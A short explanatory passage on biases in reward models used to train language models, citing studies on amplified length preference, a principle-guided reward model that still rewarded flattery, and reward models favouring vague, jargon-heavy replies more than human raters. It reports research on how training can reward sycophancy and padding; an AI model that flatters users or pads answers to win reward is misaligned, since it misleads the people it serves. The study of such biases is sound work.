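Raters choose longer replies more often, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. This preference is not purely an error, since a longer reply is sometimes more complete. Two methods that weakened the link between length and the reward model's score also made the model less accurate overall, and more than doubled its failures on requests where raters preferred the longer reply.

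Written instructions do not always remove a bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model chose between replies according to principles that discourage flattery, but the reward model trained on its choices still rewarded flattery.

However, not every bias in a reward model comes from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgements. The models favoured agreeable replies about as much as people did, but favoured vague replies and jargon much more than people did.
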